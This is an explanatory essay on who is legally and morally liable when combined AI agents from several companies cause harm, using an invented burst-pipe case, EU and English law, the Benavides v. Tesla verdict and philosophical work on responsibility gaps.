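One could argue that the law requires only reasons people can use. The CJEU says the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people give their view and contest the decision, and BEUC considers an explanation meaningful only as far as people can act on it. On this view, the applicant needs to know what to correct, dispute or improve. A counterfactual can provide that without any account of what happens inside the model, so it doesn't matter that nobody can fully explain a large language model.

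One objection to counterfactual explanations is that a reason the applicant can use may not be the one that produced the decision. Several counterfactuals are usually true, and the lender chooses which to report. Suppose a model lowers the scores of people who live in a certain district, and an applicant from that district would have passed with either a different address or 300 euros more income. "With 300 euros more income, you would have got the loan" is true and easy to act on, but it hides the district penalty, which the applicant would most want to challenge.

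The law requires more than a useful explanation. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", and US lenders may not omit a principal reason. So the lender in this example would be taking a legal risk by omitting the address if it counted heavily. But the applicant cannot tell from the letter that anything is missing, and someone with access to the models and records would have to look for it. Even with a court's help, that can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain its assessment, and the customer was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

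## Who is legally liable when a combined system causes harm?

An explanation can show that a figure was wrong, but to get compensation, a victim has to find a legal rule that makes some person or company pay. If one company built the whole system, the victim at least knows whom to sue. A combined system can have several makers, and each can blame the others.

Srinivasan (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes the hard case as one in which company X's agent passes work to agents from companies Y and Z, and the harm comes from their interaction rather than from any single output.

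### A burst pipe

In this invented example, the owner of a flat goes away for a week in January and tells a home assistant from company X to save energy without letting the pipes freeze. X's agent uses an online directory to pick a weather agent from company Y and a heating agent from company Z, a combination nobody at X has ever tried.

1. Y's agent reports an outside temperature of 14. According to its documentation it uses degrees Fahrenheit, so this is −10 °C.
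2. X's agent passes on the number without a unit.
3. Z's agent works in Celsius, takes 14 for a mild day and turns the heating off.
4. A pipe freezes and bursts. The water does 12,000 euros of damage to the owner's floor and 8,000 euros to the downstairs neighbour's furniture.

Y's agent was right about the weather, and Z's agent would have been right to turn the heating off at 14 °C. Y could have prevented the flood by sending the unit, X by converting the figure, and Z by rejecting a temperature that had no unit. Other companies may also be involved. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that firms selling agents mostly get their models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones.

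### Contract

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed recent account of how English law would treat such cases. The Taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that its statement doesn't bind the courts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly by contract.

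A contract claim may also be the owner's easiest route, because it depends on what X promised, and the owner may not need to know which agent failed. If X promised to keep the flat above 5 °C, the owner has to prove the promise, the drop in temperature and the damage. If X promised only to run the service with reasonable care, the owner also has to prove carelessness, which requires someone to look inside the system. The neighbour has no contract with any of the companies.

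X will then want to recover that money from Y and Z. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) discusses the usual contract terms for this, such as warranties, liability limits and indemnities (promises to cover another party's loss). But X's agent chose Y and Z while it was running, so X may have only the standard terms that its software accepted. If Y's terms cap its liability at the last monthly fee, say 10 euros, X might recover only 10 euros from Y, even if Y was mostly to blame. A&O Shearman calls developers in this position the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass on to their suppliers what they owe their customers.

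### Negligence

The neighbour can sue for negligence. In English law, that means proving that a company owed the neighbour a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, that this caused the damage, and that the damage was foreseeable.

Whether a company owes a duty depends partly on its place in the supply chain. A&O Shearman report that, in the Taskforce's view, the developer of a specialised application may owe one if it should have known that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. A developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it couldn't foresee. Z sells software that controls heating, so frozen pipes are an obvious risk. Y sells weather data to anyone and could argue that it had no reason to expect its data to control a boiler. X's position is weaker than Y's because, according to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thinks that a developer is more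 likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

The neighbour can prove a lack of care without showing that an agent was careless. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the negligence may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed a system. The neighbour could argue that X should never have let its agent connect a heating system to services that nobody had tested together. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. This defence would probably fail here because confusing two units is such an old mistake. It would be stronger if the failure arose only when two particular models exchanged messages.

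Causation is easy to prove with a full trace. The flood wouldn't have happened if any one of the three companies had handled the unit properly, so all three failures pass the but-for test. If nobody recorded what the agents sent each other, the neighbour knows only that the heating went off.

English courts have a partial remedy for missing evidence. Mandagere explains that if the defendant's own breach of duty made something hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The leading case, from 2010, concerned an employer that had failed to measure its workers' exposure to noise. The remedy helps only against a company that had a duty to keep records. X arguably should log what it sends to a heating system, but it is less clear that Y must keep every temperature it has reported.

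Experts can also fill gaps by experiment. Suppose an expert gives Z's agent the input "14" 100 times and "14 °F" 100 times, and it turns the heating off 97 times without the unit and twice with it. That would easily meet the standard of proof in civil cases, which requires showing that the missing unit was more likely than not the cause. Showing this would be much harder if Z had replaced its model since January.

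The but-for test still fails when causes are redundant, as with three scoring models that all refuse a loan. In such cases, English law sometimes accepts a "material contribution" to the damage instead. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this rule applies when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply it to AI. If three suppliers had each carelessly built one of the scoring models, the applicant could argue that all three contributed to the refusal.

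The rule has limits, though. According to Mandagere, there must be several wrongdoers, and the damage must be something that would not have happened without their conduct taken together. If only model A's supplier was careless and the other two models were right to refuse, the applicant would have been refused anyway and couldn't use the rule against A's supplier. (A refused loan is also a purely financial loss, for which English negligence law rarely gives compensation unless the defendant took on a responsibility to the claimant.)

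A more generous rule comes from *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Scientists couldn't establish which exposure had caused the disease, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that courts might relax the test similarly because AI is opaque. But A&O Shearman note that courts haven't applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so at present it wouldn't help with a claim for wet furniture.

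X might also argue that Z's agent made its own decision and so broke the chain of causation. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child. A child's actions usually don't break the chain, even when they are deliberate.

### Can a company be liable for an agent as it is for an employee?

Under English law, companies can't be vicariously liable for AI agents as employers are for their employees, according to Mishcon de Reya. One party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable too, and AI has no legal personality. X therefore wouldn't have to pay on this basis when its agent did something that would be negligent in a person. If an engineer at Z carelessly removed a unit check, however, Z is vicariously liable for the engineer.

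Some organisations, however, have duties that they can't hand over. Hospitals have such a duty toward their patients, but the neighbour has no such relationship with X. In the Taskforce's example, a National Health Service hospital trust uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and it has to claim a contribution from the developer afterwards. This would help a patient even more if the tool combined agents from several companies, since the patient could sue the trust and leave it to work out which company was at fault.

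Srinivasan argues that the equivalent doctrine in the United States requires someone to have authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this authorisation breaks down when agents delegate to other companies' agents. X arguably gave its authorisation in advance, much as a builder who tells a foreman to hire whichever electrician is free can't easily deny any part in the choice. That would connect X to its own agent's choice, but it would not settle whether X must pay for a mistake inside Z's software.

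In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, "agent" has its legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected each time. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. The judge dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

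Under this theory, the vendor itself can be held liable, because the discrimination laws in the case cover employers' agents as well as employers. In May 2025 the judge also let the age discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they suggest that a vendor can't always avoid a claim by arguing that its customer made the formal decision. The credit-data firm in the loan case is in a similar position, although credit law has its own definitions.

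### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after December 8, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage.

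Software is now a product under these rules. The introductory notes (recitals) to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The owner's floor and the neighbour's furniture | Yes |
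| Family photos that the water destroyed on a laptop | Yes |
| Stock in a shop on the ground floor | No, because it is used only for business |
| A loan refused because of a misread payslip | No, because the loss is purely financial |

A manufacturer is liable for its own product and for any defective component that it integrated or connected, or allowed someone else to connect. The victim can also sue the component's manufacturer. X's liability for the agents of Y and Z depends on whether they count as components under its control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. X could argue that it did nothing more than this. The neighbour could answer that X's own software made the connection and that the owner had no part in the choice. The neighbour seems to have the better argument, since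 the exception fits products that customers connect themselves, but the directive doesn't mention software that picks its own components.

If X won that argument, the neighbour could still sue Y or Z, as long as what they supply is itself a product. Z's agent should qualify because it is software. Y might claim that it supplies only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The recitals treat a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component, but only if it is within the control of the system's manufacturer. Y's liability may therefore depend on how much control X had.

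A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product, so Z can't defend itself just by showing that its agent works well on its own. X would have trouble defending an assistant that drops units. Y has the best defence, because its documentation gave the unit. A component manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product.

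### Help with proof

Once the neighbour has presented a plausible case, the court must order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. The directive then allows several presumptions:

- If a company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include products that lack a logging function required by law.
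- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of the presumptions.

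These rules help most when one company has the evidence. X can disclose everything it has and still be unable to show why Z's agent turned off the heating. The directive leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law, so the neighbour may need to sue all three companies to get all three sets of records. If a court presumes that Z's agent was defective because Z withheld its logs, that presumption does not extend to X or Y.

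The directive also would not apply to a hobbyist who wrote Z's agent and gave it away for free outside any business. X would still be liable if it had built the agent into a commercial product.

In England, the neighbour would probably have no such claim against X if the home assistant were just an app. A&O Shearman explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a thermostat with the assistant built in. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software.

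### When several companies are liable

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage under the EU directive, they are jointly and severally liable. This means that the victim can demand the full amount from any one of them, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. The difference matters most when one of them can't pay. Suppose a court assigns 50 percent of the 20,000 euros to X, 20 percent to Y and 30 percent to Z, and Z is bankrupt:

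| | Victims receive | X bears | Y bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 20,000 euros | 16,000 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Several liability | 14,000 euros | 10,000 euros | 4,000 euros |

(The first row assumes that national law leaves Z's share with X. A different rule could spread it over X and Y.)

With joint and several liability, the victims don't need to know each company's exact share, but they still have to establish that each company they sue is liable. X can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victims, but it can agree not to seek reimbursement from the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a small enterprise. If Y were such a company and had this agreement with X, X would bear the full 20,000 euros.

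California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since January 1, 2026, rules out a different defense. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell describes the law as a guardrail that will still work as the technology changes.

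AB 316's wording bars all three companies from using the defence that the AI acted autonomously, although Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of them can't use it. The main difficulty for victims is that the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. X can still blame Z, and Y can argue that nobody could have foreseen what X's agent would do with a temperature. Each of these arguments may be legitimate, and a court would struggle to decide among them without a record of the messages.

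### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what a jury can do when it has enough evidence. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

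Tesla argued that the driver's negligence was a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between an earlier fault and the harm. In August 2025, the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the crash. Exlitem's *Jury awards $329M in fatal Florida crash* reports that the jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the responsibility. The jury set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes about $43 million of the compensation, for a total of $243 million with the punitive damages. It doesn't owe the driver's share, about $86 million.

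The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which sides with Tesla, listed the appeal as pending after the Chamber filed a brief in July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). That limit would be about $128 million.

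The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But Tesla's 33 percent share of responsibility measures its part in the harm relative to the driver's, while punitive damages punish how Tesla behaved. A company with a minor share could in principle have behaved very badly. The news site Electrek stresses that the jury saw internal Tesla evidence and considered how the company marketed Autopilot.

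A jury could divide the burst-pipe damage in the same way, using judgement rather than a formula such as the Shapley value. But the jury in *Benavides* only had to compare one driver with one company. To compare X, Y and Z, a jury would need to know what the agents sent each other, and Srinivasan points out that most such systems don't record enough to show this.

### Article 25 and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

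The EU's AI Act mostly regulates companies before any harm occurs, but it affects who had which duties. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the lender in the loan case used a general office assistant to score applicants, the lender would become a provider. The assistant's original provider would have to cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

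Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This makes sense for a lender with two long-standing suppliers, but it is hard to see how it would work for an agent that finds its suppliers in a directory during the run. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not even know which other agents took part. The EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

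The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Unlike the product directive, it was not limited to physical damage and lost data, so it could have helped the refused applicant. But it would have left national law to divide liability among several wrongdoers, so it wouldn't have settled the dispute between X, Y and Z.

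The applicant may still have a claim under the GDPR, since the document reader recorded a wrong income. Under Article 82, companies that take part in the same processing of personal data and are responsible for the damage are each liable for all of it. A company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The applicant would still have to show that recording the wrong figure breached the regulation and caused a loss, such as the higher interest on another loan.

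### Does the law need new rules?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that English law can already deal with harm from AI and needs no special liability regime, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the view that AI is uniquely disruptive, which he calls "technological exceptionalism". A related Lawfare article argues that liability law has adapted to major social and technical changes for centuries with little overhaul. Judges also had to deal with railways and factories, which involved many companies too.

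Srinivasan disagrees because existing rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system and that its developer is known. When agents choose each other during a run, no person has chosen the combination. One of her examples is the US rule on component parts, which assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts beforehand. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product from components that nobody at X had heard of.

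The disagreement between the Taskforce and Srinivasan is fairly narrow. Courts could decide that X is the assembler without new legislation, and the Taskforce is confident in existing law because courts can extend it step by step in this way. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. Its task was to explain how existing law would probably apply, so its statement isn't evidence that existing law gives good results. Srinivasan objects mainly to the lack of evidence. She wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, also wants it to be "easier to legally prove what caused AI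 harm", according to *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*.

Flexible principles also don't help much if a claim costs more to bring than it is worth. The neighbour lost 8,000 euros, and a few days of an expert's time could cost that much. A company facing a claim for millions can afford the reruns and the arguments about foreseeability.

Srinivasan suggests several ways to allocate liability, including a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. In the burst-pipe case, the neighbour could then sue X without first finding out what Y and Z did. X would have a reason to keep good logs, because it would need them to rebut the presumption. It would also have a reason to let its agent use only suppliers that accept a fair share of the risk. X is also better able than the neighbour to test the combination.

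One objection is that X may be a small firm that has connected the agents of much larger companies, and the presumption would put even more pressure on the firm in the middle. Another is that it may be unclear who the orchestrator is. If X's agent calls Y's, and Y's agent then chooses Z's, both X and Y have acted as orchestrators. A legislator could put the presumption on the company that took the customer's order, which would usually be easy to identify, but Y might then have less reason to be careful about which agents its own agent uses.

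The liable party must also be able to pay, and insurance may not cover the loss. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Such exclusions are hard to apply to combined systems. If Y's weather agent is an ordinary program and X's agent runs on a language model, X and its insurer could argue for years about whether the flood arose from generative AI.

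In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner go further. They argue that when many systems are so interconnected that nobody can identify which action caused the harm, the law should compensate victims from an industry-funded pool instead of looking for an individual culprit. The neighbour would then have to prove only the damage and that this kind of system caused it. The EU's product directive already lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, when no one is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

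A fund would pay victims faster, but it could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If each company's contribution depended only on its sales, adding a check for missing units would not reduce what Z pays. Contributions could instead rise with the harm a company's agents cause, as car insurance premiums do after an accident, but the fund's administrators would then need to know which agents were involved. The fund would also need clear limits on what counts as an interconnected system. Otherwise, harm caused by a single company's faulty agent could qualify, and careful companies would pay for that company's mistakes.

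## Can a combined system cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

A court can make a company pay for harm without finding that anyone behaved badly. Moral responsibility depends more on what people could have known and done. The argument that combined systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible goes like this:

1. A party is responsible for a harm only if it had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
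2. In some combined systems, every person and company involved had too little control or too little foresight.
3. The AI components can't be responsible themselves.
4. Some harms therefore have no responsible party.

The first premise is widely accepted, though *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* notes that foresight includes what someone could reasonably be expected to know, so careless ignorance is no excuse. The third is the consensus that Porter and colleagues reported. Most of the dispute is about the second. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defends it by arguing that neither the developer nor the user who prompted an agent can predict what it will do, since it may make things up or follow instructions that a third party has planted.

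### Many hands and learning machines

The second premise draws on two older ideas. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted by Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. According to Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), she described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with dismissing bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it.

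The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argued that they can't in principle predict what a learning machine will do, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible, and society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. One of the paper's examples, retold in Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the best behaviour, but can't predict what a lift will do on a particular occasion.

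Either problem can occur without the other. Many people can contribute to a ministry's decisions even if it uses no computers, and an engineer who builds and operates a learning robot alone shares the blame with no one. Combined systems often have both problems. Solozobov adds that a human organisation has a chain of command that determines who is ultimately responsible. An AI agent that directs others has formal authority but sees little of their reasoning, while the agents below it control their own steps without knowing the wider context.

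However, someone may be responsible even if nobody can identify them. If the companies in the burst-pipe case had kept no logs, someone might have been careless without the neighbour ever learning who. Unpredictability alone may not create a responsibility gap either. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI can create such gaps but denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

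### Two factories and a river

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines the control half of the argument with an example. Two factories store a pollutant beside a river, and 15 kilograms of it will kill the fish. Both factories dump everything they have. Jiang and Naumov count a party as responsible if one of its available actions would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. This is a strict version of the principle of alternative possibilities, the much-disputed philosophical idea that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

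| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who could have guaranteed that the fish survived? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | Only A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Both A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

When both factories are responsible, each can blame the other, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. When each has 20 kilograms of pollutant, there is a responsibility gap because the fish die and no single party could have prevented it. By this definition, there is a gap even if only A dumps its pollutant, because A could not have stopped B from dumping its own.

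A lender would create the same situation if it used two models and refused every applicant whom either model rejected. If both models wrongly rejected someone, neither supplier alone could have prevented the refusal by supplying a better model.

The gap shrinks if the factories act in turn and the second knows what the first has done. Suppose A goes first. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because the outcome depended only on B. If A dumps, there is still a gap, since A could not have guaranteed that the fish survived and B can no longer save them. In general, let vᵢ be the action of party i, and let γ be the statement that the harm does not happen. When n parties act in order, party i is responsible if

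$$\neg\gamma \;\wedge\; \exists v_i\,\forall v_{i+1}\dots\forall v_n\;\gamma$$

This means the harm happened (¬γ) and, given what the earlier parties had done, party i could have taken an action (∃vᵢ) that would have prevented it whatever the later parties did (∀).

The order in which agents decide can also change who is responsible. In an example from *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), one woman and two men enter a dance competition, which requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't. The designer of an agent pipeline could likewise end it with a component that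 can repair any earlier mistake.

It is hard to work out whether a gap can occur in a large system. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, so both are probably harder than NP. Surprisingly, checking that a system has neither diffusion nor gaps is only Π₂-complete. A system of ten parties with one yes-or-no choice each is still manageable, because a computer can go through all 1,024 combinations.

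### Responsibility for the gap

If factory A dumps first, it isn't responsible for the dead fish under this definition, but it is responsible for the gap, because B would have been responsible for any deaths if A had held back. Jiang and Naumov call responsibility for a gap second-order responsibility. They compare it to a conference at which nobody reviews a paper. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible, but if the chair never assigned one, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody else is.

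With three factories there can be a second-order gap too, and then we have to look for someone responsible at the third order. But Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once, in order, and the harm was avoidable, someone is responsible at order n or lower. If the harm was avoidable, some series of actions would have avoided it. If everyone except the last party followed that series, the last party could have prevented the harm by following it too, and is responsible at the first order. If the first departure from the series came earlier, the order can rise by at most one for each step earlier.

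In the refused loan, models A and B voted to refuse and C voted to approve. Suppose they voted in that order, each knowing the earlier votes. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed an approval, because two refusals were still possible whatever either of them did, and by the time C voted the refusal was certain. But if A or B had voted to approve, any refusal would have depended on C. Both are therefore responsible at the second order. (The responsibility would presumably pass to the credit-data firm that supplied the models.)

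Under the theorem, some party is always responsible, but the reason for blaming that party can be odd. Here A is blamed for depriving C of a deciding vote, but if anything was wrong with A's vote, it was that it relied on a misread income.

The definition also leaves out foresight. In the burst-pipe case, company Z's agent could have prevented the burst by leaving the heating on, so Z is responsible at the first order. But the agent had no way to tell that the temperature it received was in Fahrenheit. Whether that excuses Z depends on whether Z should have made its agent reject numbers without units, which is a question of reasonable care. The theorem therefore addresses only the part of the argument about control.

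### Responsibility voids

A looser definition of responsibility leaves far fewer gaps. Braham and van Hees require only that a person is capable of acting responsibly, contributed causally to the outcome, and could have acted in a way that was less likely to contribute. The person need not have been able to prevent the outcome. A factory that dumps 20 kilograms is therefore responsible even if the other factory does the same, because it would not have contributed to the outcome if it had dumped nothing.

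This seems closer to how people usually judge such cases. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses to support an innocent prisoner, most people would surely blame the board, but the strict definition holds nobody responsible, because the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency and the governor can't overrule the board.

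Some gaps remain, which Braham and van Hees call responsibility voids. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say at which of two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Two AI agents would be in a similar position if one had to report a temperature to the other and neither could tell whether the other used Celsius or Fahrenheit. But if one of them can also send the unit, its developer has a better option and the void disappears.

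Braham and van Hees also prove that a decision procedure can't have all three of these properties:

- There is no dictator, meaning no one can force every possible outcome alone.
- There are no voids.
- There is no fragmentation, meaning that everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for the same features.

They illustrate fragmentation with a hiring committee that has a three-way tie between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are specialists in social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

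Accepting fragmentation to avoid voids seems reasonable. In the loan case, the AI vendor would be responsible for the misread income and the credit-data firm for how its models used that income. Braham and van Hees also prefer fragmentation to voids, though they warn that it makes responsibility less transparent and easier to dispute. The refused applicant might have to complain to three companies, each about a different aspect of the decision. The theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation can occur under some combination of choices, not that either occurs often.

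Responsibility for votes that produce the doctrinal paradox is disputed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible if a committee adopts a result that every member opposes because it combined their majority views on each separate question. Braham and van Hees reply that members could have prevented the result by voting strategically, against their real views. Duijf and Van De Putte examine whether there can be cases where nobody is responsible even when such voting is acceptable. Braham and van Hees's reply is harder to apply to AI, since a scoring model that only estimates risk can't vote strategically. Its supplier could program it to, but its scores would then no longer report the risk it estimated.

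### Can someone fill the gap?

One reply to the original argument is that whoever chose the combining rule is responsible. Somebody decided that two votes out of three would be enough to refuse a loan, and that person could have chosen differently. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes a related view, that people become responsible by choosing to deploy systems they neither understand nor control.

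Every useful rule gives some wrong results. A lender could avoid all wrongful refusals only by approving everyone. If the designer tested several rules and chose the one with the fewest errors, the designer is responsible for that choice but has done nothing blameworthy. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but normally aren't responsible for what the children do as adults. The comparison is imperfect, since developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but it shows that creating something isn't enough to make someone responsible for everything it does.

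List's own solution starts with organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no one was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that the company itself should have counted as a responsible agent. An organisation qualifies if it can make and act on moral judgments, has access to the relevant information, and controls its choices. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments for this purpose. List thinks an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, though the systems that existed in 2021 did not.

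This works well for a single company with bad procedures. But in the burst-pipe case, X, Y and Z never formed an organisation. They had no common management or ethics committee, and nobody could have asked them as a group to justify what they were doing. Each company can still be responsible for its own conduct, but that brings back the problem of many hands.

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that such gaps may exist but do little harm. In one example, an engineer builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, even if the vehicle was unpredictable. Gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If so, they don't encourage carelessness, because careless people can still be blamed and punished.

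Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, as a calamity is. This objection is mostly about words, since Königs could rename the phenomenon and still ask what harm it does. Champagne also argues that nobody can take precautions against a truly autonomous machine. But this argument applies only to machines whose decisions have no causal link to their makers. A developer today can at least measure how often an agent confuses two units.

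Combined systems present a more serious difficulty for Königs. The engineer in the example does everything alone because Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, though Königs expects some of the conclusions to carry over. When several companies are involved, each may test its own component thoroughly while nobody has the job of testing the combination. If each has done all that can reasonably be expected of a component maker, the threat of blame gives none of them a reason to test the combination.

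Königs could answer that somebody was careless in letting untested components work together. In the burst-pipe case, that is a fair criticism of X. There would be a real responsibility gap only if everyone had taken reasonable care, including those who allowed the components to combine. This could happen, particularly with a rare failure that no sensible test would have found, but in far fewer cases than the original argument suggests.

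A society can also assign responsibility in advance. List proposes allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers the requirement that AI be moral too demanding. It also argues that agreements to transfer responsibility work only by applying independently justified rules about group responsibility. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they aren't to blame for the harm.

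Taking responsibility in this sense can settle who must explain, apologise or pay, but it can't make someone blameworthy for a harm they had no way of preventing. A lender could name a manager who answers for every refusal, but this would only decide in advance whom to blame unless the manager could inspect the models and stop them.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Solozobov explains that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they could not prevent, and so protect the companies behind the system. Burgess (2026) also warns against looking for a human scapegoat in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*.

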